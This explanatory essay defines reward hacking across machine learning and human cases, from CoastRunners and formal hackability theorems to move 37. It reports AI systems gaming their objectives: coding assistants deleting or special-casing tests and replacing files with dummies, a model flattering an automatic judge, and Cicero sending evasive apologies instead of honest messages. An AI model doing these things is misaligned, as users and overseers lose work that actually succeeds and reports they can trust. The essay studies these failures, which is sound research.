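# Defining reward hacking for humans and artificial agents

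## What a definition of reward hacking has to settle

Reward hacking is collecting a reward without doing what the reward was for. The phrase comes from machine learning, where it refers to a common fault in programs that learn from a score. Writers have since applied it to students, taxpayers, athletes and drug users, and they disagree about whether it still means the same thing in those cases. Much of the disagreement is about who, if anyone, gets to decide what a reward is for.

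A student who copies another student's homework answers can earn a good mark without learning the material. In *Specification gaming*, an article for the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare this to artificial agents that satisfy the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They call this specification gaming, and many authors use that term interchangeably with "reward hacking".

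A program asked to fix faulty code might leave the code as it is and rewrite the automatic tests that check the result so that they pass. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* lists overwriting test functions among the behaviors called reward hacking. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) reports that today's AI agents often write the expected answers straight into their code or attack the tests themselves.

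In both cases the score goes up without the result it is supposed to measure. But the student submitted false material to be marked, while the program changed the marking itself. The student also knows what homework is for, belongs to the class, and will have to answer to the teacher if caught. It is much less clear whether a program can owe anyone anything and, if it can, what it owes the people who wrote its tests.

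### The term in machine learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. After the agent acts, a rule called the reward function computes a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that actions that brought high rewards become more frequent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the reward function as an implemented object that takes in information about the state of things and outputs a real number. Training shapes the agent's policy, which is the rule that says what the agent does in each situation.

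Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. Turning the block upside down also raises that face and is much easier than stacking, so the agent flipped it. The height of the face was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the researchers wanted. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy optimises the reward as implemented, regardless of what the designer had in mind.

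Papers on the subject usually trace the term to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a reward hack as a clever, easy solution that formally maximises the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it may shut off its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it may make more of them. The paper also imagines an agent that stumbles on a programming flaw in its reward function and gets enormous reward from it. "From the agent's point of view, this is not a bug", Amodei and colleagues write; it is just how the environment works, and as good a strategy as any other for getting reward.

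The 2016 paper put several causes under one heading, from imperfect sensors to an agent that tampers with the sensor counting its score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) split them into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The copying student is gaming the marks, while the program that rewrites its tests looks more like a tamperer. Papers have not drawn this line consistently. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) has a toy garden where the agent should keep tomatoes watered but can instead stand on a square that alters its own observations. It classes this as reward gaming, whereas the 2018 paper counts interference with observations as tampering. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls the distinction "somewhat imprecise", because a reward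 function could in principle forbid every kind of tampering whose effects show up in the state of the world. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes flawed rewards from poorly restricted learning environments, and acknowledges that this line is fuzzy too. The distinction between gaming and tampering is part of the term's history, but the definition of hacking depends little on it, because in both cases the agent gets the reward without serving its purpose.

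Goodhart's law underlies many of these cases. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that uses more bleach the more it cleans, until someone rewards it for using bleach and it pours the bleach down the drain. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that pursuing a proxy usually helps at first, but then the correlation breaks and further pursuit does harm. The severity depends on how the gap between the two (the goal minus the measure) is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the gap follows a normal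 distribution, but when extreme gaps are common enough (a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's), the very highest scores go with worse outcomes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also allows for a harmless case, in which the proxy stays informative even at its highest values and the goal rises to its maximum. This work explains why a score and its purpose diverge, but a definition of reward hacking also has to settle whose purpose counts.

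### A definition in two versions

The machine-learning definitions mostly appeal to what a designer intended. *AI Safety Gridworlds* goes further and describes an agent getting "more reward than deserved", which raises the question of who decides what a program deserves. This causes no trouble for a robot arm in a laboratory, because the team that writes the reward knows what it wanted. Other rewards may have no designer, or several who disagree. A definition that covers both people and programs has to leave open who decides what the reward is for, and this report gives two versions of it.

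**Thin version.** An agent hacks a reward when it gets it in a way that fails the standard the reward is there to serve.

**Full version.** The same, with a condition: the standard must have a claim on the agent's conduct.

Both are tools for comparing cases, and neither is a quotation. "Reward" covers whatever the agent gets for scoring well, including a grade, a lower tax bill or a pleasant feeling. The "standard" is what the reward is meant to serve. A standard has a claim on an agent when the agent ought to heed it and so is accountable for ignoring it.

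Biology and the social sciences have a concept close to the thin version, which John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) call proxy failure. Their paper, *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, opens with an example from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared plague paid rat catchers for every corpse. The corpses piled up, so the officials switched to paying one cent per tail and opened the offer to everyone. Soon tailless rats were running about the city, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some residents had started rat farms. When the scheme ended, the farmed rats went free and the rat population surged. The paper's account of proxy failure has four parts: a regulator, its goal, the agents it rewards or selects, and the proxy it uses to do so. None of the four needs awareness, so the agents can be peacocks, embryos, or competing representations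 inside one brain. John and colleagues note that "hacking" and "gaming" usually suggest human intentions, and they want a description that works without them.

That reach is useful, but it also causes a problem. On a familiar evolutionary account, sex is pleasant because the pleasure led our ancestors to have children. A couple who use contraception get the pleasure without the child. If reproduction is the standard, the thin version puts them in the same category as the student with the copied homework. Most people will feel that this is wrong, and the obvious explanation is that evolution gives the couple no obligation to reproduce. The full version builds in that explanation, so it does not count them as reward hackers.

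The Lego arm, however, poses a problem for the claim condition, because it had no access to the researchers' wish and no way to recognise it. If a standard can bind only something capable of recognising and following it, then no standard binds the arm, and the full version of the definition excludes the arm along with most of the early examples that gave the phrase its use. The definition was supposed to start from such simple learning programs, but dropping the claim condition to keep them risks covering contraception too.

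One could respond in three ways. One could accept the thin version and say that the couple do hack a reward, in a descriptive sense that implies no fault. One could accept the full version and say that the Lego arm hacks only in a loose sense, because the real failure is the designers'. Krakovna and colleagues come close to this when they blame such behaviour on misspecification of the task and not on any flaw in the learning algorithm. Or one could loosen "claim". A slow clock fails a standard even though it has no obligation to keep time, and perhaps makers' purposes set a standard for a program in the same way. But on the evolutionary story, natural selection made us, so if a maker's purpose is enough, contraception counts as reward hacking again. To avoid this, one would have to add that only makers with actual intentions count, and then say why.

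### One teacher, one grade

Whether a standard binds someone depends partly on authority, a word people use for at least three things. Suppose a teacher sets a history essay and will enter a grade for it.

A teacher has the power to give the reward, but so do the clerk who types grades into the school register and a pupil who has stolen the clerk's password. Neither the clerk nor the pupil can decide what the grade is for.

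The teacher has the standing to decide what the grade is for. If she announces that the essay is practice in weighing sources and that spelling won't count, that settles the grade's purpose, and a pupil who announces the opposite doesn't change it. Entering grades in a register doesn't give someone this standing.

A definition also has to settle whether the grade's purpose places a demand on the pupils. Pupils in her class ought to weigh the sources themselves, so one who buys an essay has ignored a demand that applied to him. A teacher with the standing to decide what the grade is for can usually make such demands, but not always. Suppose she adds that the grade should also reward pupils who gave up their Christmas holiday to work on the essay, in a school that forbids holiday homework. A boy who writes an excellent essay over two evenings in January gets the grade without meeting that part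 of its purpose. He has cheated nobody, because the teacher may decide what her grade records but not how he spends his holiday.

Political philosophers have long worked on related distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates de facto authority, where people generally obey a state because many of them believe it has the right to rule, from normative authority, which on one prominent account is a power to impose duties by issuing directives. It also describes a workplace manager whose directive overrides an employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient, but may not override the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. The entry is about states, and its three concepts of authority are not the teacher's three, but two of its points also apply to grades. Getting obedience differs from having a right to it, and that right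 can have limits.

From here on, "authority" means the standing to say what a reward is for, and "power" means the mere ability to give it. What an authority says the reward is for ordinarily binds those who seek it, within limits like the one on Christmas. One company usually has both authority and power over a program in training, which may be why engineers have not needed to distinguish them in their definitions.

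### Questions to ask, and things to keep out

Every case then gets the same four questions.

1. What is the reward?
2. What is the standard that the reward is there to serve?
3. What is the source of that standard: which person, text, practice or point of view fixes it?
4. How does the agent stand to the standard? It may know of it or not, accept it or not, and a standard may or may not be able to bind it at all.

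These questions are easy to answer for the homework. The reward is a mark, the standard is learning the material, the standard comes from the teacher and the school behind her, and the student knows all this and is answerable for it. The answers are less clear for the program that rewrites its tests. In training the reward is a score, but in ordinary use there may be no reward. The standard is working code, for which passing tests is only a proxy. That standard might come from the user who asked for the code or the company that trained the program. The fourth question is harder for the program than for the Lego arm, because the program received the request in plain language. Rogero reports that models sometimes cheat against explicit instructions while referring to those instructions in their written reasoning. It is reasonable to ask whether this is enough to make the model answerable for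 following them, a question that hardly arises for the arm.

A good definition also has to exclude incompetence. A student who works hard and fails the exam has missed both the standard and the reward. Amodei and colleagues make a similar distinction for machines. They class reward hacking as a problem of wrong objectives, which lead to bad results even after perfect learning from unlimited data, and treat poor learning of a right objective as a separate problem. Real cases can be hard to classify this way. Rogero counts as reward hacking an image classifier that was supposed to detect pneumonia but instead picked out scans from hospitals with high pneumonia rates, then did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Under the 2016 scheme, that looks like a sound objective and badly chosen data. Under the thin version, the classifier was reward hacking on the scans where the hospital predicted the answer,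 because it scored well without diagnosing pneumonia, but was merely incompetent on the unfamiliar ones.

A definition should also exclude plain disobedience. Breaking a rule is reward hacking only when the agent gets the reward by breaking it. A pupil who refuses to write an essay defies the teacher but gets no grade for refusing.

Clever solutions are harder for a definition to exclude. Suppose a pupil finds a two-line proof where the textbook takes a page. The teacher didn't foresee it and it saved the pupil an hour, so it fits the phrase in *AI Finds A Way*, an "effective but unintended way to obtain reward", if that phrase is taken alone. Yet the short proof shows exactly the understanding that the mark is for. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the view of even a real exploit depends on what the observer wants. A researcher who only wants to know how good an algorithm is at finding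 solutions should be pleased by the flipped block, but someone who needs blocks stacked should not. They place welcome and unwelcome surprises on a single spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell them apart. Both versions of the working definition ignore surprise and depend on whether the standard failed, which helps only if somebody can say what the standard was without first considering whether they liked the result.

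## A racing boat that circled for points, and a Go move that only looked wrong

In the best-known case of reward hacking, the researchers had a standard in mind before they saw the result. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei for the AI company OpenAI, describes how the company trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course.

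The company wanted to measure how well learning programs did at racing games, and it used the score as the reward because it assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its score was still on average 20 percent higher than that of human players and, according to the post, higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

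Later accounts change some of the details. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, extra reward that designers add to make a task easier to learn, and *AI Finds A Way* treats CoastRunners as an Atari game. In OpenAI's own account, the points were the game's score, and the company ran its experiments through software called Universe. It matters a little who invented the points, because if they came with the game, the researchers adopted a measure designed for human players, who mostly want to finish a race anyway and may only need points to make it more fun.

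The reward was the game's score, and the standard was finishing the race. That standard could come from what most people understand the game to be about or from what the researchers wanted, since the two agreed. As with the Lego arm, nothing in the agent's training indicated that this was a race. So the boat, like the arm, was reward hacking under the thin version and probably not under the full one.

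The remedies that OpenAI proposed would all have supplied that information. The agent could have learned by imitating people, nearly all of whom would try to finish. People could have rated its runs, and perhaps a very small amount of this feedback would have kept it from going in circles. Or it could have trained on many similar games and learned a "common sense" reward from them, since racing games are typically about finishing. This last standard would come from how racing games usually work, regardless of what the researchers wanted. OpenAI acknowledged that this could go wrong. An agent trained on games with a small penalty for driving off the road might treat leaving the road as minor even when the stakes are much higher.

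### Two rewards that can come apart

A much smaller, invented version of the game helps explain the formal definitions. The boat chooses once among three actions in a three-lap race. The researchers care about how many laps it completes, and the score is the proxy.

| Action | Score | Laps |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 3 |
| Circle | 120 | 1 |
| Drift | 10 | 0 |

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* has a definition that compares rewards two at a time. Take a set of policies, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the amounts of the two rewards that a policy π collects on average. The pair is hackable relative to that set if the set contains policies π and π′ with

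J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are a hackable pair if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable. Going from always racing to always circling raises the score from 100 to 120 and cuts the laps from 3 to 1, so score and laps are a hackable pair.

The main theorem is that nearly every pair is hackable once policies may choose at random in any proportions. A pair escapes only if one of the rewards is trivial, so that every policy collects the same amount of it, or if the two are equivalent, so that they put all policies in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant reward, but the theorem exempts equivalent rewards too.)

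Trying to repair the score shows why so little escapes hacking. Suppose the game's makers cut the points for circling from 120 to 60. Racing now beats circling, and circling beats drifting, on both score and laps. But the problem remains if the boat can also toss a coin to choose between racing and drifting. That policy averages 55 points and 1.5 laps, while always circling scores 60 points and completes 1 lap, so switching from the coin toss to circling still raises the score and lowers the laps.

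The proof compares a policy like circling with mixtures of the best policy and the worst. By score, circling matches racing five times in nine and drifting otherwise, because 10 + 90 × 5/9 = 60. By laps, it matches racing only one time in three, because 3 × 1/3 = 1. Any mixture that races more than a third but less than five ninths of the time, such as the coin toss, has a lower score than circling but more laps. The two fractions are equal only if circling earns exactly 40 points, and at 39 or 41 the pair is still hackable. At 40, the score always equals 10 plus 30 times the laps, so the two rewards are equivalent.

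This happens because expected reward is linear. It is the sum, over every situation and action, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy gets there, with later visits given less weight. Each policy can be pictured as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward as a steady slope across the space of points. If two slopes point in different directions and there is room to move, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. No such step exists if one slope is flat or if both rise in exactly the same direction. Even a small error in the proxy usually tilts its slope a little, which is enough to make such a step possible.

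In tasks with many steps, policies can be mixed in more than one way. In a hallway, mixing "always go left" with "always go right" could mean choosing once and sticking to it, or choosing again at every step, and the two lead to different visit counts. The proof deals with this by showing that a set of policies with room to vary in every direction also has room to vary in its visit counts. Looking only at policies that come close to the best possible proxy score, or only at nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still have enough room to vary.

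Finite sets of policies are different because there are gaps between the policies. If the boat can only race, circle or drift, with no coin tosses, then giving 60 points for circling makes the pair unhackable. For any finite set with at least two policies that differ in their visits, and for any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent. Giving 100 points for circling is an example. Racing and circling then tie on score, and no change that raises the score can lower the laps. This guarantee is limited, because a boat that maximises the score may still circle and get the top score for one lap out of three. Under the thin version, that is reward hacking even though the pair is formally unhackable.

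*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* illustrates the finite case with a robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen. If each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Ignoring differences in value between rooms can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (worth 3).

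A hackable pair of rewards need not lead to any hacking, and a lot depends on the environment. If circling is removed from the small boat game, the two rewards can't rank the remaining options in opposite orders, even if the agent chooses between the two actions by coin toss. *AI Finds A Way* makes a similar point about the real game, where the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been placed slightly differently or there had been no lagoon. The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it counts differences that nobody would worry about. An agent could in principle solve climate change and wash no dishes, which would earn low proxy reward and high true reward, but it is very unlikely to discover this while learning to wash dishes.

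### Doing worse than a reference

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find this approach too restrictive because a practical proxy is hardly ever an exact rescaling of the true reward. They also point to two awkward cases. If someone trained an agent on the exact opposite of what they want, the true reward would fall, but that opposite was never a reasonable proxy. Optimising a reasonable proxy could also lead to mediocre behaviour that nobody would call hacked. A definition therefore has to say what makes something a proxy and how bad the result must be.

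Laidlaw and colleagues answer both questions with a reference policy, which they call the base policy. Laidlaw, in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a short talk about the paper, describes it as the behaviour that a designer may have had in mind when writing the reward, or that produced the data from which a program learned the reward. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy does. In symbols, with R for the true reward,

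J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R).

Their main illustration is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward is a shorter total commute for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary human driving, which serves as the reference, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimised average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the ramps onto the highway. Highway traffic then moved freely and the average rose, while the cars on the ramps stood still indefinitely.

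In the small boat game, suppose the designers pictured a beginner who races half the time and drifts half the time. With this beginner as the reference, score and laps correlate perfectly, because a score of 100 always comes with 3 laps and a score of 10 with 0. The beginner averages 1.5 laps. Optimising the score leads to circling, which completes only 1 lap, so circling is reward hacking.

Now suppose the designers pictured a much worse player, who races one time in ten and drifts otherwise. Score and laps are still perfectly correlated, but this reference player averages only 0.3 laps. Circling is an improvement on that, so by the same definition it isn't reward hacking, even though the boat's behavior hasn't changed. If the designers had instead pictured players who either race or circle, higher scores would go with fewer laps. The score wouldn't count as a proxy, so circling wouldn't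 count as hacking it either.

Drawing the line at the reference policy makes sense for judging whether training was worthwhile. A designer whose new policy falls below the reference might have done better to keep the old one, while a designer whose boat mostly drifted before training has gained. But this doesn't settle whether the boat earned its points by racing. The choice of reference also affects the real case. Circling in the lagoon is clearly worse than what human players do, since most of them try to finish, but it may be no worse than an untrained boat that steers at random and never finishes.

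The reference policy also provides a remedy, which is probably the best argument for defining reward hacking this way. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Roughly, it is the gain in proxy reward minus a penalty for straying from what the reference policy visits, and the penalty is heavier when the correlation is weaker. The bound covers only policies that do nothing the reference policy never does. In the boat game, a reference policy that only races and drifts rules out circling in the lagoon. Racing all the time then scores highest, which is what the researchers wanted.

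They tried the definition in five simulated settings. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but the true reward fell when they optimised the proxy without constraining the policy. The last two columns below give the true reward, where higher is better. The scales differ from row to row.

| Setting | Proxy | True reward | Reference policy | After optimising the proxy |
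|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed | Shorter total commute | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of some decisions | Includes that cost | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Diabetes | Puts saving money on insulin first | Patient's health | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Language model | Smaller model of human preferences | Larger model of human preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Tomato garden | Watered plants, plus a bonus for standing where all plants look watered | Watered plants | 5.86 | 2.35 |

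The researchers picked these settings because they contain familiar cases of reward hacking, so the results show that the definition covers accepted examples, but not that it excludes everything it should. Read literally, the definition may also cover a training run that goes wrong and leaves the boat drifting. That run has produced a policy that does worse than the reference, and one could still call the policy "optimised for" the score. But a boat with 10 points has gained hardly any reward, and we would ordinarily call its problem incompetence.

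### Move 37

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, played a Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's) on the fifth line from the edge. *AI Finds A Way* quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who recalls that Go players learn from a young age to play this move only on the third or fourth line. Some players thought AlphaGo's operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was watching with colleagues in DeepMind's London office, where even the expert explaining the game to them paused, taken aback. They spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would unfold, and AlphaGo eventually won.

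At the time, the move resembled the boat's circling in that it was strange, no teacher would have recommended it, and it came out of training on a reward. But AlphaGo's training rewarded winning at Go, which was what DeepMind wanted, so the move earned its reward by helping to achieve that goal. Players now regard the idea as reasonable, and Lanctot cites a 2023 paper which found that human play has improved because of such moves.

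Krakovna and colleagues put move 37 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of their spectrum of unexpected solutions, which is ordered by how correctly the task was specified. This sorts the two cases properly, but a specification is correct only if it matches what the designers want, so move 37 would belong elsewhere on the spectrum if they had wanted something else. Suppose DeepMind had built AlphaGo to teach beginners orthodox shapes, and had rewarded wins as a rough proxy for good teaching. The same move would then have been a bad lesson that earned full reward.

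Some real cases are harder to classify. Meta built a program called Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and broken alliances, and trained it not to send messages that misstated its plans. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, says in *AI Finds A Way* that it sometimes sent nothing when an honest answer would have put it at a disadvantage. In the next round it would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time, and the other player often forgave it. Zijlstra explains the honesty rule as good strategy, since each lie makes the other player less likely to trust the next message. If that was the rule's whole purpose, the excuse served it well enough as long as Cicero didn't use it on the same person twice. If anyone at Meta wanted honesty for its own sake, Cicero followed the rule's wording but defeated its purpose.

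Move 37 was surprising but wasn't a hack, and hacks can also be predictable. *AI Finds A Way* reports that most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions. At a 2021 competition on NetHack, a game about retrieving an amulet from a dungeon, many high-scoring programs stayed in the early levels and killed monsters for points. Anyone who knew about CoastRunners could have predicted something similar, but it was still a hack because the programs scored points without getting closer to the amulet.

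Harm is also a poor test for reward hacking. The boat hacked its reward, but OpenAI calls its behaviour "harmless and amusing" in the context of a video game. A program can also do harm without hacking anything, for example by sending spam when a spammer rewards it for doing so.

Unmet intention comes closest to defining reward hacking, but on its own it covers too much. A drifting boat also disappoints its designers, yet it gets almost no reward. An intention matters when it determines what the reward is for, and designers can hope for other things too. Suppose one researcher wanted the boat to take the scenic outside line, and it won the race along the inside. He may be disappointed, but the reward was never meant to encourage scenic routes.

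### Whose true reward?

Both formal definitions take a true reward as given, and neither has a term for the person whose goal it is. A hackable pair even stays hackable if the two rewards swap roles. An arcade owner, for example, might care about points because a record score on the board attracts customers, and use laps as a rough guide to points. She would be disappointed by the boat that races, since it completes 3 laps but scores only 100 points. Score and laps are still a hackable pair, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer the researchers' goal to hers.

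Laidlaw and colleagues mention a "true reward underlying the system designer's intent", but the designer doesn't appear in their formula, and any function can take the place of R. People could therefore disagree about the true reward, even in the paper's own settings. In the diabetes simulation, the true reward is the patient's health. A patient would surely agree with that choice, but an insurer might care mainly about cost and treat health as a rough guide to future bills. In the pandemic simulation, the true reward includes the political cost of certain decisions. A public health official could reasonably think that political cost has no place in the standard, and would then consider the so-called proxy the more accurate of the two rewards.

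Language models add a further difficulty, because nobody can write down what people want from a chatbot's answers. The researchers used a large model of human preferences as the true reward and a smaller, less robust one as the proxy. They didn't train a chatbot directly on the large model because they found that, with enough optimisation, a chatbot could hack that too. So the true reward in this experiment is itself a proxy for what people would prefer, which leaves open whose preferences it should represent.

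Leaving the true reward unspecified is not a mathematical mistake, and it does no harm where one team chooses both the reward and the goal. It is harder to ignore outside the laboratory. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* lists, alongside CoastRunners, universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and boost their ratings. Nobody can compare those ratings with a true reward until somebody says what the ratings are for.

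### Is it only a wrong reward?

There is a case for dropping the word "hacking" altogether, because it blames the program for a mistake in the reward. Training looks for behaviour that collects a lot of reward, and in CoastRunners it found circling. The designers didn't want the boat to circle, but they had chosen the reward, and each time circling earned reward, the training procedure made it more likely. On this view the model merely finds the maximum of a misspecified reward. OpenAI's post fits this view fairly well, since it refers to a misspecified reward function and never to hacking, although it does describe the agent as subverting its environment.

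This seems right about blame in the boat's case. But we need a standard to call a reward misspecified, just as we do to call it hacked. Points for hitting targets are the wrong reward only if somebody wanted the boat to complete laps, and the arcade owner has no complaint about them. Calling the reward "misspecified" instead of "hacked" therefore doesn't settle whose standard counts.

The two words also differ in that a reward is misspecified whatever anyone does with it, whereas hacking is something a particular policy does. In the small boat game, the score is equally misspecified whether the boat races or circles, but only the circling boat gets its points by failing the standard. Krakovna and colleagues observe that when a reward is slightly misspecified, a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate solution quite unlike the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss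 it and stay closer to what the designer wanted. Both algorithms have the same reward, so calling it misspecified doesn't distinguish what they do.

An agent can also hack a proxy reward without maximizing it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* notes that some known examples aren't optimal even by that measure. The CoastRunners agent scored 20 percent higher than human players on average, but another loop might have scored higher still.

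It isn't always obvious that the reward was wrong, either. *AI Finds A Way* lists CoastRunners among its cases of flawed rewards, along with an experiment on the war game StarCraft II. Researchers rewarded programs for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The programs let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the enemy off.

Its other group, poorly restricted environments, includes early experiments on the same StarCraft challenge. Without the extra rewards for damage, the programs learned to run out of the area where the researchers' software controlled the units. The game's fairly competent built-in AI then took over the fighting. Rewarding victory in battle seems reasonable, and the researchers repaired the boundary rather than the reward. *AI Finds A Way* points out that if they had penalised the programs for handing over control, the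 case would have counted as a flawed reward. The classification seems to depend on the repair at least as much as on the original fault. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, where the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever, the researchers made both kinds of repair, enclosing the playing area and adding a penalty for leaving it.

Reward hacking sometimes arises from a combination of causes. A programmer training an agent to play Pokémon Red rewarded it for reaching screens it hadn't seen before, so that it would explore. The agent left the first room quickly, then got stuck in the starting town beside some animated water and flowers, which kept producing slightly new images. This happened only because the agent was rewarded for novelty, the scene was animated and the agent saw raw pixels. The programmer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to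 explore the rest of the map.

A defender of the misspecification view can reply that the specification includes the environment, which is how Krakovna and colleagues use the term. This saves the claim, but if the specification is everything the designers set up, then any failure that isn't due to weak learning is a misspecification by definition, and the word no longer implies that the reward was at fault.

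The boat couldn't have known better, but that doesn't follow from the reward being misspecified. Suppose OpenAI had hired people to play CoastRunners for comparison, paid them by the score, and told them it wanted to see how quickly people finish the race. One of them discovers the lagoon and circles there all afternoon. He has found the same way to maximise the same badly chosen reward, and the company should have thought harder about how to pay him. But he knew what the money was for and took the job on those terms, so the bad pay rule is at most part of an excuse. Coding assistants that cheat on tests have usually also had the task explained to them in words, and some cheat when there is no reward to maximise.

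## Coding assistants that cheat on tests when no reward is given

In 2025 a Reddit user complained that Claude, a language model from Anthropic, had "just casually deleted my test file". The file held unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and check whether it gives the right answer. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports that the tests were failing and that Claude deleted them instead of fixing the bug. Other assistants leave the tests in place and special-case them, which means writing code that recognises the exact inputs in a test and returns the expected answers.

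Many people would call it reward hacking when a coding assistant cheats on tests, but it is hard to say what the reward was. The CoastRunners boat was still in training, while an assistant used at work has normally finished training. The developer gives it no points, and passing the tests doesn't change the assistant.

### One name for two things

*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, argues that people use the phrase for two things that need separate names.

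Misspecified-reward exploitation happens when training reinforces a strategy that earns a model high reward but that its developers would have preferred the reward function not to favour. The boat and the Lego arm are both examples. Diagnosing it requires knowing which reward the developers trained the model on and what they wanted that reward to favour, so watching the model is not enough.

Task gaming is cheating on a task described in the prompt. The term refers to the behaviour, whatever its cause. Deleting the test file is one example. Another is when a model adds a sentence to its answer telling an automatic judge that the answer deserves a high score.

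Cheating on a task and earning reward in training often coincide. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a case from OpenAI's training of a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI asked the model to repair a body of code so that all the unit tests passed. After an error involving an outside software library, the model wrote a dummy version of the library, then replaced 19 other files with dummies until every test passed. This cheating also earned reward in training.

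Misspecified-reward exploitation can also occur without task gaming. Rogero describes how OpenAI trained a model with a reward that happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used its outputs to train further models, several of which became fixated on creatures. The mentions were more of a habit than a way to cheat, since they didn't help the model game any task it had been set.

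As an example of task gaming without a misspecified reward, *Confusion around the term reward hacking* cites experiments in which models started to cheat after training on documents about reward hacking, with no reward for cheating. It also suggests, more speculatively, that a sound reward might teach a model to be persistent, and that this persistence might carry over to tasks where it can only "succeed" by cheating. Similarly, a child whose parents praise her for never leaving a question blank could start copying answers, though nobody ever rewarded her for copying.

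The post suggests keeping "reward hacking" for cheating during training and using "task gaming" for cheating when no reward is given. The distinction matters in practice because repairing the reward helps only if a bad reward caused the cheating. Otherwise, developers might do better to make the model more willing to admit failure. The post allows that the distinction would be less clear for a model that wanted reward for its own sake, but says that nobody seems to have observed one.

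A model that hacks its reward in training fails its developer's standard, whereas one that games a task fails its user's. These standards can conflict. For example, a model that learned to flatter people because flattery scored well has failed its developers, but many users will be pleased with it.

### An argument about a deleted test

The post credits Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, with an earlier version of the distinction. In a 2025 discussion on his forum page, Byrnes complained that people were using "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for the behaviour of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that sometimes lied and cheated. The boat got a high reward for going in circles, but Byrnes asked what objective o3 scores highly on when it deletes a unit test for an ordinary user. It can't be the user's opinion afterwards, because the user didn't want cheating, or the literal request,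 because erasing a test isn't debugging on any reading. If the user had written "don't cheat" in the prompt and o3 cheated anyway, Byrnes argued, it would have done the opposite of what was specified.

Another participant replied by distinguishing the goal, which is what people want from a model, from the proxy, which is how they score it. Researchers kept the goal in their heads with older systems, but people write it into the prompt for language models. The proxy is still separate, such as a program that runs the test file and counts the passes. On this view, adding "don't cheat" to the prompt states the goal more fully but doesn't change the proxy, so a model can disobey its instructions and still score highly.

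The reply also argued that the name for a model's behaviour shouldn't depend on whether its scores were used for training, or were ever meant to be. Suppose you build a set of tasks, with a program to score them, and lend it to a friend. Your friend runs a model on the tasks, and it scores highly by doing things you didn't want. It would be odd if you had to ask your friend whether those scores were later used to train the model before you knew what to call its behaviour.

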